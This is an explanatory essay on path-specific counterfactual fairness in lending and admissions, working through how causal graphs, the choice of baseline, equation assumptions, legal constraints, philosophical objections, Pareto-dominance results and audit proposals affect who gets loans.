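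Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, show how to make counterfactually fair predictions when the direction of some arrows is unknown. A search algorithm learns as much of the graph as the data allow, and background knowledge settles some of the remaining arrows. A feature may then be downstream of $A$ in all the graphs that are still possible, in some of them, or in none. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that are downstream of $A$ in none of these graphs. Zuo and colleagues also prove that if nothing in the graph influences $A$, which is plausible for sex, every feature is downstream of $A$ either in all the possible graphs or in none. In school records of 395 students, the features downstream of sex were study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. A model without sex and these features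 had a typical error of 3.51, compared with 3.49 for a model that used everything.

The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the data are not a selected sample. A lender's repayment records violate the second assumption if they cover only the people who got loans.

PSCF also needs the arrows between the features downstream of $A$, not just a list of those features. Suppose that, within each sex, every extra year of credit history ($H$) goes with 1,000 dollars more income ($I$) on average, and every extra 1,000 dollars of income goes with a quarter of a year more history. History may influence income because employers check credit reports, or income may influence history because well-paid people get credit sooner. If the noise is normal, both graphs fit the data equally well, and income and history are downstream of sex in both. Suppose also that the direct path and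 every path that begins with $A \to H$ are unfair, and that those that begin with $A \to I$ are fair.

- If history influences income, the woman's history rises to 10 years and her income to 42,000 dollars. She scores 52 and gets the loan.
- If income influences history, two of the four missing years come from women's lower incomes, which counts as fair. Her history rises only to 8 years, and she scores 46 and gets no loan.

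From here on, income and history do not influence each other.

### The paths and the baseline

The table gives the scores of four applicants under different verdicts. Men are the baseline except in the last column.

| Applicant | Income, history | Uncorrected | Direct path unfair | Direct and history paths unfair | All three paths unfair | Direct and history paths unfair, women as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
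| First woman | 38, 6 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 56 | 40 |
| Second woman | 42, 7 | 45 | 49 | 53 | 61 | 45 |
| First man | 46, 8 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 46 |
| Second man | 52, 10 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 54 |

If the history path is classified as unfair instead of fair, the second woman gets a loan. If the income path is also reclassified as unfair, the first woman gets one too. No data can show whether these classifications are right. A legislature or regulator would have more authority to make them than the bank, which has a financial interest in the result.

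The first woman could argue that employers' discrimination lowered her income and that the bank is now passing that discrimination on. The bank could reply that it is responsible only for how it treats its applicants. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a similar disagreement in philosophy between a local view, which applies justice only within a particular relationship, and a global view.

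The bank can also argue, on practical grounds, that PSCF would treat her as if she earned 46,000 dollars, but she would have to repay the loan out of 38,000. In hiring, correcting a biased rating may well bring it closer to an applicant's real ability, but correcting her income on paper gives her no more money and could leave her with a debt she can't afford. Better terms or a subsidy might help her more.

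The baseline is also a policy choice that can't be checked against data. If the direct and history paths are considered unfair, three of the four applicants get loans when men are the baseline, but only one does when women are. In the second case, the first man could fairly complain that the bank removed its discrimination against women by refusing him a loan.

This happens because the bank lends to everyone above a fixed score. If the bank had money for only two loans, swapping the baseline wouldn't change who got them, because it lowers every score by eight points and leaves the ranking unchanged. It would still matter which paths were judged unfair. If the income path were judged fair, both men would get loans, but if all three paths were judged unfair, the second woman would replace the first man. In nonlinear models, swapping the baseline can change the ranking too.

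### The form of the equations

The bank's statisticians would choose the form of the equations. They can test parts of it, such as whether incomes vary equally among women and men, but not how a woman's income relates to the one she would have had as a man. Suppose all three paths are unfair and a woman has an income of 30,000 dollars and six years of history. With additive noise, her income as a man would also be 4,000 dollars below average, so her corrected income is 38,000 dollars and her score is 48. If the luck and talents that affect women's pay were unrelated to those that affect men's, the best estimate of her corrected income would be the men's average of 42,000 dollars, and she would score 52 and get the loan.

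Data can refute particular forms of structural equations, but even interventional data on every variable cannot refute the assumption on which this woman's loan depends. Zuo and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe structural equations as generally unfalsifiable even with such data. Instead of relying on the assumption, the bank could report bounds on her score. If the bounds include 50, the bank still needs a rule for deciding.

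### Permission to use the applicant's sex

When the direct and history paths are treated as unfair, PSCF adds eight points to every woman's score. The second woman, with $42,000 and seven years of history, scores 53 and gets a loan. A man with the same record scores 49 and does not. The bank can explain that her record would have been better without the unfair influences, but the man would have got the loan as a woman with the same record, and the doctrine of disparate treatment forbids that pattern.

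In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider an applicant's sex in a credit decision, although many mortgage lenders must record it so that regulators can monitor them. A bank may therefore have the data for an audit but not be allowed to use it in PSCF. Guessing sex from first names would not solve the legal problem, and each wrong guess would shift someone's score by eight points. Leaving out the features on unfair paths avoids using sex at decision time, but discards what those features reveal about each applicant.

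### Can sex or race change while the person stays the same?

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the question that PSCF tries to answer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, focus on modularity, the assumption that one can change each causal mechanism in a model without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic, arguing that belief in the Pope's authority and going to Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is rather than effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would have changed, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of Catholicism with its practices held fixed.

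They argue that the same is true of sex in the Berkeley admissions case. The expectation that men study mathematics is part of what sex means socially, so an arrow from sex to department choice misdescribes the relationship. In the lending example, one could say that borrowing in a husband's name was part of what it meant to be a wife. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that "discrimination" both describes and evaluates an action, so no counterfactual test can detect it without a moral theory of what is fair.

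In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) describe a lender that refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns 40,000 dollars. The claim that she would have got the mortgage with an income of 60,000 dollars is fairly clear. But to claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina, we have to decide what else about her would have been different. They conclude that social categories often cannot be hypothetically changed in this way.

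One reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant approach in causal inference. In one experiment, for example, researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to CVs, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This reply works for the direct path, because the bank could run its own model with a different entry for sex. It doesn't help with the mediators that PSCF corrects, because the bank's perception of the woman's sex did not shorten her credit history.

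Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer a more general reply. They treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level attributes and relations, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird has been trained to peck at red things, we can say that redness causes the pecking, even though every red thing is some particular shade. Likewise, changing a person's race means changing the attributes that constitute it. The model no longer requires changing race while leaving its constituents alone, which is impossible, but it does require a list of what constitutes race and what race merely causes.

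This choice can decide who gets a loan. If credit history is an effect of sex and the history path is fair, PSCF corrects only the direct path, and the second woman has 49 points. If a shorter history is part of what being a woman means in this society, the bank can't change her sex and leave her history as it is, so she has 53. Mossé and colleagues show that the counterfactual can be coherent, which seems a good answer to the claim that it never makes sense. But the bank now has another assumption to defend, and Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing the comparison still requires moral judgement.

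Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) directly criticises the preprint by Chiappa and Gillam. In its example, Jamal, a Black pupil, has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there after adjusting for that school's racial gap, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. The article asks which of these counterparts determines whether an employer treated Jamal fairly.

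PSCF partly answers this. The gap within a school leaves out the influence of race through the choice of school, while the national gap includes it, so choosing between them partly means deciding whether that path is fair. But the method doesn't determine whether the bank or employer should estimate the gap from pupils in one town, one state or the whole country. The article also suggests that people adjust the list of unfair paths until they like the results, in which case the causal model adds nothing. That is a real danger if the bank can revise its list after seeing who gets loans, but less so if it has to apply the same list to later applicants.

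American courts ask counterfactual questions. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination in employment, which Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described its test as changing "one thing at a time" and checking whether the outcome changes. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, argue that this test is inherently ambiguous. Even if the test is clear, it fits the direct path much better than it fits rewriting an applicant's income and credit history.

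### Does causal fairness make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of causal fairness. Their main theorem is about people who judge policies, not about groups of applicants. These people may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they agree on which applicants are worth accepting at all and on the ranking within each group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they would all prefer another policy that is also within the budget.

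For example, suppose a bank can make 100 loans and has 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Sixty of the men and forty of the women have good records and a 90% chance of repaying, while everyone else has a 50% chance. If the bank chose borrowers by lottery, women would get about 50 loans and borrowers would repay about 70. The bank could instead lend to the forty women with good records, eleven other women and 49 men with good records. Women would then get 51 loans, and borrowers would repay about 86. Anyone who cares about repayment, lending to women or both would prefer this to the lottery.

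The theorem states that, for almost every distribution of people's actual and counterfactual features, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are as rare as a single point on a line. The main conditions are:

- Fairness means that, among people with the same value of some summary of their features, changing $A$ along the unfair paths leaves the average decision unchanged. The summary has finitely many values, and each group can have at least two of them.
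- The value of accepting a person with their actual features and the value of accepting them with their counterfactual ones have a joint density. Roughly, neither value determines the other.

In their admissions example, 100,000 hypothetical applicants apply to a college that sees only their race and test score. The unfair path is again the one from race through educational opportunities and coaching to the score. The college values graduation and gives a bonus for admitting applicants from an under-represented group. Its best path-specifically fair policy is to admit everybody with the same probability, whatever their score. Other policies produce more graduates and a more diverse class.

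The lottery follows from a second theorem. Suppose there are finitely many possible scores, and an applicant with any score could have had any other score if their race had been different along the unfair path. Fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across the scores they might have had with a different race. For the applicants with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if every score in it gives the maximum, so all applicants must have the same chance. Admission can still depend on features that race does not influence. If the college also knew applicants' ages, for example, it could admit by age, but still not by test score.

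This argument assumes that any score could have become any other. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if a change of race always shifted the score by a constant, the college could fairly use two cut-offs that differ by that constant. The first theorem would not apply to this example either, because the actual score would determine the counterfactual one. PSCF with additive noise assumes this kind of fixed shift, so the lottery result does not apply to the lending example. But Nilforoshan and colleagues expect fixed shifts to be rare, and the bank's data can't prove them wrong. To avoid the lottery, the bank has to defend the fixed shift, which is the same assumption about individuals that an applicant could dispute.

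The first theorem also depends on judging policies only by their results. A woman whom the officers marked down has a complaint even if the bank's overall results are excellent. If the results themselves reflect past discrimination, as the officers' scores do, a fair policy should do worse by that measure. Repayment is a harder case for defenders of causal fairness, because unpaid loans harm both the bank and the borrower.

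### Audits of average effects

Recent applications of path-specific analysis to real data tend to be audits, which estimate an average effect and leave everyone's decision unchanged. An audit needs the graph, the verdicts, a baseline and past records that include $A$, but not a form for the equations or the right to use $A$ in new decisions. In the lending example, an audit would report that women lost four points on average through the direct path and another four through the history path. PSCF has to calculate how many points each individual woman lost.

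Zhang and colleagues' study of pulse oximeters is a good example of an audit. They examined the path from race through oxygen measurements to ventilation, with white patients as the baseline. Their data covered 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one Boston hospital.

| Effect of being Black along this path | Hospitals across the US | Boston hospital |
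|---|---|---|
| Patients who received invasive ventilation | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The path includes patients' true oxygen levels as well as the device's error, so the device may not be responsible for the whole effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that ignoring the other measurements taken after admission could exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign. Still, a hospital could use such results to decide whether to replace its oximeters, without working out what any particular patient's reading would have been if they were white.

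Berarducci and colleagues have automated this kind of audit. Their web prototype, FairMind, computes the effects from a dataset, and a language model then writes a report. Someone has to divide the features into common causes and mediators but doesn't have to specify the arrows within each group, so there is less to dispute. The division can decide the result, however. When they treated family relationship as a common cause in their second analysis of the Adult data, they found "no substantial discrimination". A reader of a fluent automatic report could easily miss that this conclusion depends on how one variable was classified.

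### Evidence for regulators

Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that a lender publish its graph and its verdicts on which paths are fair before using a model. Every decision would come with a signed record of the applicant's features, the prediction, each path's contribution and a digital fingerprint of the graph. The lender could not quietly switch to a more convenient graph after a complaint. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which requires conformity assessments and technical documentation for high-risk systems, and to European restrictions on fully automated decisions.

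This would help refused applicants, who may not know now what they would have to dispute. A signature would confirm which graph the lender used, but the graph could still be wrong.

The evidence for the proposal's measure of harm is also weak. The measure is essentially PIU, and Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it on 10,000 simulated applicants. In one test, applicants over 55 are at a disadvantage, and the measure attributes changes in 39% of decisions to sex. That figure should be close to zero, because sex does not influence age in their simulation. They also tested the measure on the German Credit data, but nobody can recover the applicants' sex from that data.

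There seems to be no public record of a lender, employer or public body using PSCF itself to make decisions about people. The Alan Turing Institute's entry mentions hiring, loans and medical diagnosis only as possible uses of path-specific assessment. Private use is possible, since lenders rarely publish how their models work.
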